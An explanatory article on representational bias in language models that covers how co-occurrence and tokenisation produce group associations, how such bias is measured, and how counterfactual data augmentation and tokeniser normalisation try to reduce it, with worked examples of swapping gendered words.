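# Counterfactual data augmentation and tokeniser normalisation against representational bias in language models

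## How language models come to associate groups with other words

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, from which the models learn grammar, facts, and which kinds of people are mentioned alongside which jobs, traits and feelings. Group markers are the words, names, pronouns and symbols that signal membership of a social group, such as *she*, *Muslim*, *Mary* or a hand emoji with a dark skin tone. Researchers have proposed two ways to weaken the links between these markers and other words. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of training sentences with the group markers swapped. Tokeniser normalisation changes the step that cuts text into pieces, so that comparable markers enter the model in comparable form.

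### Learning from co-occurrence

Suppose a collection of text contains 300 sentences that begin "she is a" or "he is a", and that only two jobs ever follow.

| | "she is a" | "he is a" |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 90 | 30 |
| engineer | 10 | 170 |

After "she is a", *nurse* comes next in 90 cases out of 100. After "he is a" it comes next in 30 out of 200, or 15%. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to lower its loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives *nurse* the probability *p* after "she is a", its average loss on those sentences is

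−(0.9 log *p* + 0.1 log(1 − *p*)),

which is smallest at *p* = 0.9. An even-handed *p* = 0.5 would cost 0.69 (in natural logarithms) instead of 0.33. So nothing has to go wrong in training for the association to appear; a model without it would simply predict this text worse.

In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) measured the gap between "he" and "she" across a list of occupations during the training of small networks of the time. The gap grew as the loss fell. Individual differences can be slight. In one of their examples, *doctor* was about 5% more likely after "He is a" than after "She is a", while *nurse* was about 2% more likely after "She is a".

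Real text can be more lopsided than the toy table. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, cite an English–German collection in which the masculine "der Ingenieur" is 75 times as common as the feminine "die Ingenieurin". Model output is also skewed. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that almost all of 22 language models overproduced "she" for jobs with a female stereotype, while "he" dominated for jobs with a male one. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the open model OLMo 7B with its training text and found a strong correlation between the gender shares of occupations in the text and in the model's output.

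A correlation like this could have a third cause, such as a general tilt in how people write about work. To test for this, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, went back to an early stretch of the training of OLMo 2, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). They picked professions on which the model showed a bias, flipped the stereotypical pronouns in every document that mentioned one of them, and reran that stretch of training. They tested the models on sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", where the model has to identify which person the pronoun refers to. They measured bias as how much more accurate the model was when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. This gap shrank in both models, for both male-dominated and female-dominated professions.

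The edit required only that the pronoun appear in the same document as the nurse or the engineer, even if it referred to someone else. That it worked at all is good evidence that plain co-occurrence is a cause, though probably not the only one. In a companion experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document in a batch that mentioned both halves of a fact (Paris and France, say), and the models still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline of guessing the most common answer. The models may have learned some of these facts from earlier batches or through indirect chains of association across documents, and they could learn gender stereotypes in the same ways.

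### Tokens, embeddings and the stages of training

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words, fragments or single characters. A common way of building that vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring units in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. For example, if a text contains only *mary* ten times, *many* six times, *try* three times and *amara* once, BPE first merges *m* and *a* into *ma*, because that pair occurs most often, 17 times.

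| Merge (count of the pair) | mary | many | try | amara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | m a r y | m a n y | t r y | a m a r a |
| m + a (17) | ma r y | ma n y | t r y | a ma r a |
| r + y (13) | ma ry | ma n y | t ry | a ma r a |
| ma + ry (10) | mary | ma n y | t ry | a ma r a |

If the vocabulary has room for three merges, *mary* ends up as one token and *amara* as four. The procedure uses only counts. Real vocabularies have room for many thousands of merges, but they still split the less frequent names and keep only the more frequent ones whole, as single-token names. Large text collections mention some groups' names far more often than others', so those groups can have more single-token names. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) found such group differences across several distinct tokeniser designs.

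The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings. In older systems, each word had one fixed embedding, and simple arithmetic on these embeddings produced analogies such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". In a large language model, each layer adds information from the surrounding tokens to the initial embedding, so the representation of *nurse* depends on the sentence it appears in.

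In the toy vocabulary, the embedding for *mary* changes every time Mary is mentioned and at no other time. *Amara* is split into pieces, so it has no embedding of its own. The piece *ma* also appears in *many*, and the single letters can appear in any word, so the later layers have to combine these pieces each time the name occurs.

Training usually runs in stages. Pre-training uses most of the text and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a much smaller, selected collection, often of instructions paired with good answers. Further rounds may reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Developers can change the text at any stage that uses it. The tokeniser is harder to change late, because developers choose its vocabulary before pre-training starts and every embedding depends on that vocabulary.

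### Representational bias and what it is not

Representational bias is a systematic difference in what a model associates with different social groups, apart from any decision the model makes about people. The distinction comes from older work on harms. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, call it an allocational harm when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays some groups less favourably, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist.

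Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias and found that 16% conflated representational and allocational harms. When the immediate harm was a stereotype, the researchers usually imagined it biasing a later system, such as a résumé filter. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms matter in themselves, because people use language to label groups and pass on beliefs about them. A system that makes every nurse in its stories a woman repeats the stereotype to everyone who reads them, even though it denies nobody a job.

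In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a system does, such as stereotyping, from its effect in the world, which they describe as the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. Their definition of stereotyping includes flattering generalisations, so a test for negative sentiment alone would miss some stereotypes. An association inside the model precedes both the behaviour and its effect, and may never appear in the output. This is one reason why unbiased output is weak evidence that the model itself is unbiased.

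*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) seems to overstate the link between representational bias and unfair decisions when it calls allocational bias "a direct consequence" of representational bias. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, cite a 2024 audit in which commercial models ranking résumés consistently favoured women across several industries, even though other audits of recent models keep finding the familiar stereotypes about who does which job. Allocational bias can also occur without representational bias, since a screening tool may disadvantage a group through postcodes or gaps in employment without any association to a name or pronoun.

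Representation imbalance is a separate problem, in which a text collection mentions some groups more often than others. Some researchers, including Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, call it "representation bias", which can cause confusion. In the toy table, "he" has 200 mentions and "she" has 100. Duplicating every "she" sentence would bring both to 200, but *nurse* would still follow "she is a" nine times in ten. Imbalance can also occur without any association. If "she" appeared with 20 nurses and 80 engineers, and "he" with 40 and 160, "he" would be twice as common, but you could not infer anything about the job from the pronoun. Lu and colleagues put the pronoun first in their test sentences so that the greater frequency of "he" would not be mistaken for a link with any occupation. Imbalance can still do harm by itself, because a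 model has less text to learn from about a rarely mentioned group, and that group's names are more likely to be split.

In real training data, the overall balance of gendered words can differ from the balance around particular occupations. Gadhia and colleagues examined the roughly 2.1 million instruction–response pairs used to fine-tune OLMo 3, a 2025 successor of the models above. Female-coded words outnumber male-coded ones by 7.7%, yet mentions of most of the 15 occupations they checked lean male. They also had the base model and versions from three later training stages write a total of 9,600 short narratives about workers of unstated gender. A second model labelled each character's gender, and its labels were right 90.5% of the time on narratives where the gender was known. The odds of a female character were 2.3 times those of the base model after the first stage and 3.1 times after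 the last. For all but the most male-dominated jobs, women were more common in the narratives than in United States labour statistics, but the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted. A model can therefore write about women more often across occupations while still associating some jobs with women more than others, and a single average over occupations would not show this.

### The two fixes and the causes they assume

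CDA is based on the view that unequal co-occurrence causes bias. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) give the example that "he is an engineer" is more common in text than "she is an engineer", so a system will probably learn to associate engineers with men. CDA adds a copy of each sentence with the gender swapped. In the toy table, each pronoun then appears with "nurse" 120 times and with "engineer" 180 times, so the pronoun no longer helps to predict the job.

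Tokeniser normalisation rests on the view that unequal input form is the trouble. If one name arrives as a single unit with its own embedding and another arrives as four scraps, the model may represent the people behind them differently even where the surrounding words are the same. The remedy is any change that gives comparable markers the same form or the same number of tokens. (Software libraries use "normalisation" more narrowly, for steps such as lower-casing that tidy the text before the cut.)

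Counterfactual data augmentation and tokeniser normalisation address different possible causes of bias. Swapping *Mary* and *Amara* throughout a text makes both names appear with the same words, but in the toy vocabulary *Mary* is still one token and *Amara* is four. Giving *Amara* its own token removes that difference but doesn't change the words around it. The name also stays as rare as before, and BPE split it because it was rare. The effect of tokenisation is therefore much harder to test than the effect of surrounding words, because among ordinary names the split ones are mostly the rare ones, and a difference in how a model treats them could come from either the splitting or the rarity.

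Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) has a longer history than tokeniser normalisation. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (April 2018), Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested three programs that work out which person a pronoun refers to. The programs scored an average of 21.1 points higher, on a 100-point accuracy scale, when the pronoun fitted the occupational stereotype. In their training text, more than 80% of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun were male, and male mentions were over twice as likely as female ones to include a job title. Zhao and colleagues made a second copy of that text with the genders swapped and trained on both copies. They believed they were the first to propose this.

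Lu and colleagues named the method three months later and defined it for any language task. For each training example *x* with correct answer *y*, the method adds the pair (*c*(*x*), *y*), where *c* swaps the group markers and the answer stays the same. A model can fit both versions without distinguishing between them. The one exception is gendered words that refer to a named person, which are left unchanged so that "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth".

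Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) applied CDA to word embeddings in *It's All in the Name*. They noticed that because CDA left names unchanged, it would copy a passage in which Tom is a powerful executive without altering it, and the augmented text would contain the stereotype twice. They therefore paired male and female first names and swapped those as well. They also proposed counterfactual data substitution, which swaps gendered words in a randomly chosen half of the documents and duplicates nothing.

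The recommendation to use both fixes together comes from a recent study of emoji. About half of the 3,953 existing emoji are skin-toned versions, counting each tone separately. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) examined how older emoji embeddings and four families of language models represent these skin-toned emoji. It found that token counts differed by tone in one family, and that sentiment differed by tone more widely. The paper's closing sentence calls for "tokenizer normalization and counterfactual data augmentation", although the study tested neither.

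## Measuring the bias before and after a fix

To find out whether either fix works, researchers have to measure the bias before and after applying it. They can measure it in the training text, the model's internal representations or the model's behaviour. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) uses the usual terms for the last two, calling bias in the representations intrinsic and bias in outputs, such as answers and stories, extrinsic. A fix can change the bias in one of these places without changing it in the others, so a study's conclusion can depend on which one the researchers measured.

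### Counting mentions in the text

Görge and colleagues score a text collection by counting the words that refer to each group. Their Demographic Representation (DR) score, which they adapted from a measure of model output, is

DR = ½ Σ |*cᵢ*/*C* − 1/*M*|,

where *M* is the number of groups, *cᵢ* is the number of mentions of group *i*, *C* is the total number of mentions, and the sum runs over all the groups. In a 50-million-token sample of web pages, news and Wikipedia, they counted 592,243 male terms and 235,461 female ones. The male share is 0.716, about 0.216 above an even half, and the female share falls short by the same amount. Adding the two differences and halving gives the published score of 0.216.

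A score of 0 means equal numbers of mentions. The maximum is 1 − 1/*M*, reached when every mention belongs to one group. This is 0.5 for two groups and 0.8 for five, so gender and religion scores are on different scales. The paper gives the maximum as 1/*M*, which is right only for two groups. For five groups it would be 0.2, but the paper reports a score of 0.409 for five religions. The score has no sign, so a reader needs the counts to see which group dominates.

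DR measures only representation imbalance, so it can fall to zero while the link between women and nursing stays as strong as before. To measure that link in the text, researchers have to count how often each group's words occur near particular jobs or traits.

Any such count depends on a word list. The length of the list matters little for DR: once Görge and colleagues had included the 30 most frequent gender terms, further words changed the score by less than 0.00001. Choosing the words takes more care. They checked a widely used list of 222 male–female pairs for ambiguous or stereotyped entries and kept 171. They also rejected a language model's suggestions of *monk* as a marker of Buddhism and *European* as a marker of Christianity. Some published lists even include *nurse* as a female word, so the measure itself contains the stereotype it is supposed to detect.

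### Associations between embeddings

The best-known intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair two concepts. WEAT uses two sets of target words, *X* and *Y* (male and female names, for example), and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B* (career words and family words). The closeness of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The association of a single target word *w* is

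*s*(*w*) = mean cosine between *w* and the words in *A* − mean cosine between *w* and the words in *B*,

and the effect size is

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the target words.

Here is an invented example with two names on each side.

| Name | Mean cosine with career words | Mean cosine with family words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
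| Paul | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Joan | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The male names average 0.15 and the female names −0.15, a gap of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.158, so *d* = 0.30/0.158 = 1.90, close to the maximum of 2.

To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, researchers divide the same names between the two sets in every possible way. Four names allow six arrangements, and only the original one gives a gap as large as 0.30, so the *p*-value is 1/6, or 0.17. A large effect size therefore does not guarantee statistical significance, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns. Eight names on each side allow 12,870 arrangements. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the career–family test at that size on embeddings from a large web crawl and found *d* = 1.81 with *p* below 0.001.

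Dividing by the standard deviation can make a before-and-after comparison misleading. If a fix halves every association in the table, the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.15, but the standard deviation also halves, so *d* stays at 1.90. Readers who saw only the effect size would conclude that the fix had done nothing. Conversely, a fix that scattered the individual names more widely without moving either group's average would lower *d*. A study should therefore report the plain gap as well.

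Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, according to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024). A strong association can also be accurate. With a related test, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues predicted the percentage of women in 50 occupations from the embeddings, with a correlation of 0.90. They also had to drop some African American names that were too rare in the text, along with an equal number of European American names. A test like this can therefore leave out the rare, split names that tokeniser normalisation is meant to help.

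A word has no single fixed embedding in a modern language model, so researchers have to decide which vector to use. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), an extension of WEAT, places each word in a bland sentence such as "This is ...". Li and colleagues fed each skin-toned emoji to the model alone and took the final layer's vector at its last token. If a tokeniser change turns a three-token emoji into a single token, the vector at its last token will be different, which may account for part of any change in the score.

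Li and colleagues also used a measure that covers all the skin tones at once. They trained a classifier on words of known sentiment, applied it to the emoji, and computed how unevenly the predicted negativity was spread across them. The score is zero if the classifier rates every emoji equally negative, so it cannot detect hostility that applies equally to all skin tones.

### Recovering the group from the representation

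WEAT can find only associations with the words on its lists, so a fix might remove those associations and leave the same information elsewhere in the representation. To check, researchers can cluster words by how close their embeddings are, without using gender labels, and see whether stereotypically female and male words still fall into separate groups. According to *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025), Gonen and Goldberg found in 2019 that such clusters tended to survive fixes that had removed the measured bias.

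Another way is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the group from the representation. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) did this for BERT and ALBERT, two language models from 2018 and 2019. They trained the classifier to label the models' representations of openly gendered words, such as *she* and *man*, as female or male. They held some of these words back to check that it had not just memorised the list. Then they applied it to words such as *nurse* and *warrior* in sentences that contained no gendered words. If it labels *nurse* female and *warrior* male more often than chance, the stereotype can still be recovered from the representations.

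Tokpo and colleagues record both the accuracy of these labels and how far the classifier's probabilities lie from 0.5. The second measure is needed because a classifier that gives *nurse* a 52% probability of being female, and *warrior* a 52% probability of being male, has perfect accuracy on very weak evidence. They also regroup the stereotyped words at random 100 times to find the accuracy expected by chance.

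A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information when it generates text or makes decisions. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, since a more powerful classifier might succeed.

### Preferences between sentences

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2021), in *StereoSet*, compared the probabilities that a model gives to different sentences. Each of their 16,995 items has a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless option. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are *soft*, *determined* and *fish*. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the items, and the benchmark includes only those whose labels at least three of five further workers agreed on. The items yield three scores:

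- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one. The ideal is 50.
- The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful option beats the meaningless one. The ideal is 100.
- The combined score is ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS)/50, where min means the smaller of the two numbers. The ideal is 100.

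Suppose a model has an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60. Its ICAT is 90 × 40/50 = 72. A fix then lowers the SS to 55 but also lowers the LMS to 80, so the ICAT is 80 × 45/50 = 72 again. The ICAT alone doesn't show that the model has become both less stereotyped and less competent, so researchers have to report all three scores.

The language modelling score (LMS) is needed alongside the stereotype score (SS) because a model that guesses at random gets a perfect SS of 50. Among the models that Nadeem and colleagues tested, the largest of which were GPT-2 versions from 2019, those that were better at language modelling also tended to stereotype more (a rank correlation of 0.87). A fix could therefore improve the SS just by making the model worse at language modelling.

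The SS also has weaknesses. It ignores the strength of a preference, so 51 to 49 counts as much as 99 to 1. Averages can also hide opposite tendencies. For example, a combination of three models scored 77.8 on items about mothers but 46.6 on items about Muslims. Papers also sometimes compute the scores differently. Chand and colleagues count an item towards the LMS if either meaningful option beats the meaningless one. Random guessing would succeed two times in three under this rule, although their paper still gives 50 as the score for guessing. Their LMS figures are therefore not comparable with the original ones.

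CrowS-Pairs is a 2020 benchmark of 1,508 sentence pairs, and the sentences in each pair differ only in the group they refer to. In one pair, either Terrance or Jeff annoys the neighbours with loud rap music. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely, and the ideal is again 50. The benchmark compares the probability of the unchanged words given each name, so that a name doesn't raise a sentence's score just because it is common. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would also include the name's own tokens, so a name split into four tokens could score lower than a single-token name, whatever the model associated with either.

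Many of the items are also badly made. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined samples from both benchmarks. Only 6% of StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank items, 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items and none of StereoSet's two-sentence items were free of flaws. Typos and clumsy wording explain little of this, because ignoring them raises the shares only to between 7% and 10%. The item that gave the paper its title is labelled "race". It opens with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon, and the model must then choose between an exchange student who stars in art shows and one who stars in football. A CrowS-Pairs item contrasts a Scottish racehorse with an American one.

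A before-and-after comparison tests both models on the same flawed items, so the flaws don't automatically favour either model. But a changed preference on a flawed item, such as the one about the horse, is not evidence about stereotypes, and the total score combines such changes with meaningful ones.

### Gaps in answers and decisions

Extrinsic measures score a model's behaviour on a task. BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, includes questions about short scenes that do not contain the answer. If a scene mentions a man and a woman but gives no clue as to which of them is the secretary, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Görge and colleagues report the bias score on ambiguous questions like this about gender. The ideal score is 0, but a model can reach it either by never guessing or by guessing wrongly in both directions equally often, so the score has to be reported with the model's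 accuracy.

Görge and colleagues also devised a simpler test, in which each model completed 20 sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." 100 times each. They computed DR from the gendered words in the completions, scoring the ten jobs with a female stereotype separately from the ten with a male one. In a pooled score, opposite biases could cancel out, so a model that made every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man could get a perfect 0.

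Biographies provide a test closer to a real decision. In the Bias in Bios dataset, a model predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. Tokpo and colleagues measured the gap in true positive rates, which is the share of women in an occupation whom the model classifies correctly minus the same share for men. If it correctly classifies 60 of 100 female surgeons and 75 of 100 male ones, the gap is −0.15. They also swapped the gendered words in each test biography and measured how much the prediction changed.

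That second test is a weak check on CDA, because CDA has already trained the model to give the same answer when those words change. A fairer version would use names or group words that the training swaps left out. More generally, Nadeem and colleagues point out that task measures make it hard to distinguish bias learned in the original training from bias in the task's own data, once developers have fine-tuned a model for the task.

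### Whether the measures agree

The choice of measure matters because intrinsic and task measures of bias may not change together. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two kinds across hundreds of trained models in 2021 and found no reliable correlation that held across settings. The same review cites a 2022 survey by Meade and colleagues, in which fixes that improved StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores could also change the model's general language ability, making the better scores hard to interpret.

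Even two intrinsic measures can contradict each other. Tokpo and colleagues scored BERT with a version of SEAT and with a measure based on the probability of "he" or "she" filling the gap in sentences like "_ is a doctor". One fix retrains the model until the embeddings of stereotyped words are at right angles to those of gendered words. It greatly improved the first score but worsened the second. Another, which removes a gender direction from the finished embeddings, did the opposite, so with only one of these measures, either fix could have appeared successful, depending on the measure chosen.

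This evidence comes from older systems. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the early studies mostly used fixed word embeddings. Of the later studies it reviews, some found weak correlations after fine-tuning, while others found stronger ones when researchers prompted the model or had it summarise text. Some of this disagreement may arise because studies measure intrinsic and extrinsic bias in different ways. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) proposes using the same kind of score for both, and gives the example of a 2022 study that used sentence probabilities from one dataset for intrinsic bias and a stereotype classifier on another dataset for extrinsic bias.

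The most favourable recent evidence for intrinsic measures is in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), which introduces BiasLens, a score based on a model's internal representations of concepts. On two Gemma 2 models, BiasLens correlated positively with every behavioural measure in the study, and its correlations with SEAT were 0.79 and 0.73. The SEAT correlations, however, compare occupations within a single model, so they show that the two measures pick out roughly the same occupations as the most biased. Someone testing a fix needs to know whether a model whose internal score has fallen also makes fairer decisions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues came closer to answering that by comparing many models, and the title of *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (August 2026) suggests a similar finding. A better WEAT or StereoSet score is therefore not enough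 to show that a model has become fairer in use.

### The comparison a sound test needs

Good measures can still mislead if a study compares the wrong models. Fine-tuning on any text changes a model's bias scores. Görge and colleagues found that studies of data-based fixes commonly compare the model trained on altered text only with the original model. They recommend adding a third model, trained on the unaltered version of the same text. Some invented CrowS-Pairs scores show why.

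| Model | Preference for the stereotype |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 64% |
| After control fine-tuning | 60% |
| After training on swapped text | 59% |

The swaps seem to account for a five-point gain over the untouched model, but four of those points came from the extra training and only one from the swaps. This is a realistic worry, since the control fine-tuning often accounted for much of the apparent gain in Görge and colleagues' experiments.

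The control has to match the treatment in everything but the swaps. Görge and colleagues restricted their control text to sentences with gendered terms and cut it to a similar size. Two-sided augmentation doubles the text, so the control model should train for as many steps as the augmented one. Repeating each run with different random starting conditions also helps show whether a one-point difference is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. For a tokeniser change, the equivalent control is a model that receives the same additional training with the old tokeniser.

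Researchers should then score all three models on general ability as well as bias, and include groups that the fix did not target. Görge and colleagues checked for damage to general ability with HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. Chand and colleagues measured gender, race, religion and profession bias after every fix, because changing one can affect the others. Some of these categories have few test items. Religion has 78, so a five-point shift means the model changed its preference on a net total of about four items.

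## Writing the swapped text

CDA needs copies of the training text in which only the group markers have changed. The model can also learn any other change, such as broken grammar or a false statement.

### One paragraph, step by step

Here is an invented paragraph of a kind that is common on the web:

> Maria Keller runs the night shift at a county hospital. Her manager gave her the post after she taught herself to repair the monitors. She has a master's degree in nursing. She was pregnant when she started. A portrait of Florence Nightingale, who opened her school for nurses in 1860, hangs by her desk.

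The first step is to list the group markers, which here are *Maria*, *Florence*, *she*, *her* and *herself*. *Manager* and *master's* stay off the list because people often use them for women, even though they look like male words because English also has *manageress* and *mistress*. *Nurse* stays off too, because the swap should weaken its link with women.

The simplest way to handle the sentence about pregnancy is to leave it out of the copy. Swapping its gendered words would almost always make it false, and it can't stay unchanged because the nurse is now a man. Florence Nightingale was a real person, so her name and pronoun stay the same, but the *her* before *desk* in the same sentence refers to Keller and has to change.

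The correct replacement for a word can depend on its grammatical role. *Her* becomes *his* in "her manager" but *him* in "gave her", so a list with one counterpart per word must get one of them wrong. Finally, a person or a second program compares the original and swapped text for grammar and sense. In the table, *Daniel* is assumed to be the counterpart of *Maria*.

| Original | Crude word list | Careful rewrite |
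|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller runs the night shift at a county hospital. | Maria Keller runs the night shift at a county hospital. | Daniel Keller runs the night shift at a county hospital. |
| Her manager gave her the post after she taught herself to repair the monitors. | His manageress gave his the post after he taught herself to repair the monitors. | His manager gave him the post after he taught himself to repair the monitors. |
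| She has a master's degree in nursing. | He has a mistress's degree in nursing. | He has a master's degree in nursing. |
| She was pregnant when she started. | He was pregnant when he started. | (left out) |
| A portrait of Florence Nightingale, who opened her school for nurses in 1860, hangs by her desk. | A portrait of Florence Nightingale, who opened his school for nurses in 1860, hangs by his desk. | A portrait of Florence Nightingale, who opened her school for nurses in 1860, hangs by his desk. |

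Real word swaps can produce errors nearly as bad as those in the middle column. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) applied the word lists of Hall Maudslay and colleagues to short biographies, and a woman's bachelor's and master's degrees became "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another biography, Laura became Anthony, but the phrase "teaching herself some Python" kept its pronoun. Görge and colleagues removed *manager* and *manageress* from the gender words that a language model had suggested.

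### Which copies to keep

Once the copies exist, developers have to decide what to do with the originals. Two-sided augmentation keeps both versions. Counterfactual data substitution keeps only one version of each text, either the original or the swapped one. One-directional swapping changes only text about the over-represented group. The term "one-sided" is best avoided because in *FairLangProc* (2025), a fairness software package, it means discarding the originals, while Görge and colleagues use it to mean replacing majority markers with minority ones.

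The choice matters more than it may seem, as the earlier toy collection of nurses and engineers illustrates. The figures for the two random methods are averages.

| Method | Sentences with "she" | Sentences with "he" | *Nurse* after "she is a" | *Nurse* after "he is a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 200 | 90% | 15% |
| Two-sided augmentation | 300 | 300 | 40% | 40% |
| Substitution in a random half | 150 | 150 | 40% | 40% |
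| One-directional, replacing 50 "he" sentences | 150 | 150 | 65% | 15% |

One-directional swapping removes the representation imbalance but leaves most of the association. Görge and colleagues chose it to avoid doubling the training text, and they expect a two-sided version to reduce stereotypes more.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues objected to duplication for a different reason. Nearly every word in a doubled text occurs an even number of times, so almost none occur just once, unlike in any natural text. They also swap whole documents at a time so that a person keeps one gender throughout. The plain method that Görge and colleagues tested gives each sentence a 50% chance of being swapped, so the same person could be *he* in one sentence and *she* in the next.

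### Sentences in which the group matters

CDA keeps the correct answer the same after the swap, which is only right if the group makes no difference to that answer. To find out when it does, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of chatbot requests that differ only in one group marker, either black/white or female/male. A language model sorted the pairs under a written policy. It classed 1,737 (67%) as pairs where the group should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions, and 466 (18%) as pairs where the answer could reasonably either mention the group or ignore it.

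The remaining 379 (15%) need different answers, for example because one version is impossible, a health risk differs, or the request is for a list of women film-makers. All 82 pairs from a database of public figures were in this class. These shares describe one purpose-built dataset, not web text in general, but they show that there are many exceptions besides pregnancy.

A short list of exclusions can work well for medical case descriptions with a stated complaint. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models rank emergency patients by urgency, swaps the patient's gender but skips complaints related to pregnancy and to the testicles, ovaries, prostate and cervix. In ordinary prose, the same facts can be harder to spot because they may appear only in phrases such as "her due date".

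Researchers disagree about how to handle historical facts. The careful method of Görge and colleagues skips any sentence that contains a year from 1000 to 2029 or a word from a political and historical list, such as *president*, *vote*, *war* or *died*. It would leave the Nightingale sentence unchanged. It would also skip a sentence about a 1500-metre race, but would swap an undated one about Queen Victoria.

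Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, see no strict duty for research to reproduce the world as it is, and their dataset includes a "King Victor" who complains about his mother. That seems defensible for an experiment on whether swapping works at all, but it is harder to defend for a model that people will ask about history, because the model learns facts and stereotypes from the same sentences.

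### Word lists and simple rules

Lu and colleagues' original list had 124 pairs, and they used a program that labels parts of speech to distinguish the two kinds of *her*. Such lists are still in use; the CDA function in *FairLangProc*, for example, takes a dictionary of word pairs from the user. Demir and colleagues also chose fixed rules in October 2026, although a language model could have handled names and harder rewrites. They had to swap every response their model produced during training, and calling another model each time would have been slow and might have added its own group differences.

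Their program makes all its replacements in one pass, since otherwise it could turn *he* into *she* and then back again. It changes *her* to *him* after verbs such as *gave* or before words such as *tomorrow*, and to *his* everywhere else. It leaves quotations, computer code, web addresses and fixed phrases such as *Black Friday* and *white wine* unchanged. Running the program twice restores the original text, which makes mistakes easier to trace. However, it ignores names, and it swaps every marker it knows, whoever the marker refers to. For example, it turns "His advice to his son" into "Her advice to her daughter", changing the son as well as the person giving the advice.

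The quality of the swapped text depends on the word list. Görge and colleagues require each entry to be a correctly spelled label for a group or its members, to belong to only one group, and to carry no stereotype. They also exclude personal names and compounds such as *male developer*, which a program would count twice. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, proposed 1,154 female and 1,358 male words over 15 runs. A check against word frequencies and a review by one person reduced these to 142 pairs. The pairs cover only about 56% of an established list, but the words they add are more frequent in the text than the ones they miss.

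### Pairing names

Görge and colleagues exclude names because *Jordan* can be a man or a woman and a *Markus* need not be Christian. Hall Maudslay and colleagues, who do swap names, had to choose a partner for each one. They took first names from United States Social Security records and treated each name as a point with two coordinates: *p*, the number of people of the name's more common gender, and *s*, the number of the other gender. They then paired 2,500 female names with 2,500 male ones so as to minimise the total distance between partners,

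Σ √((*p*₁ − *p*₂)² + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²),

where 1 and 2 stand for the two names in a pair.

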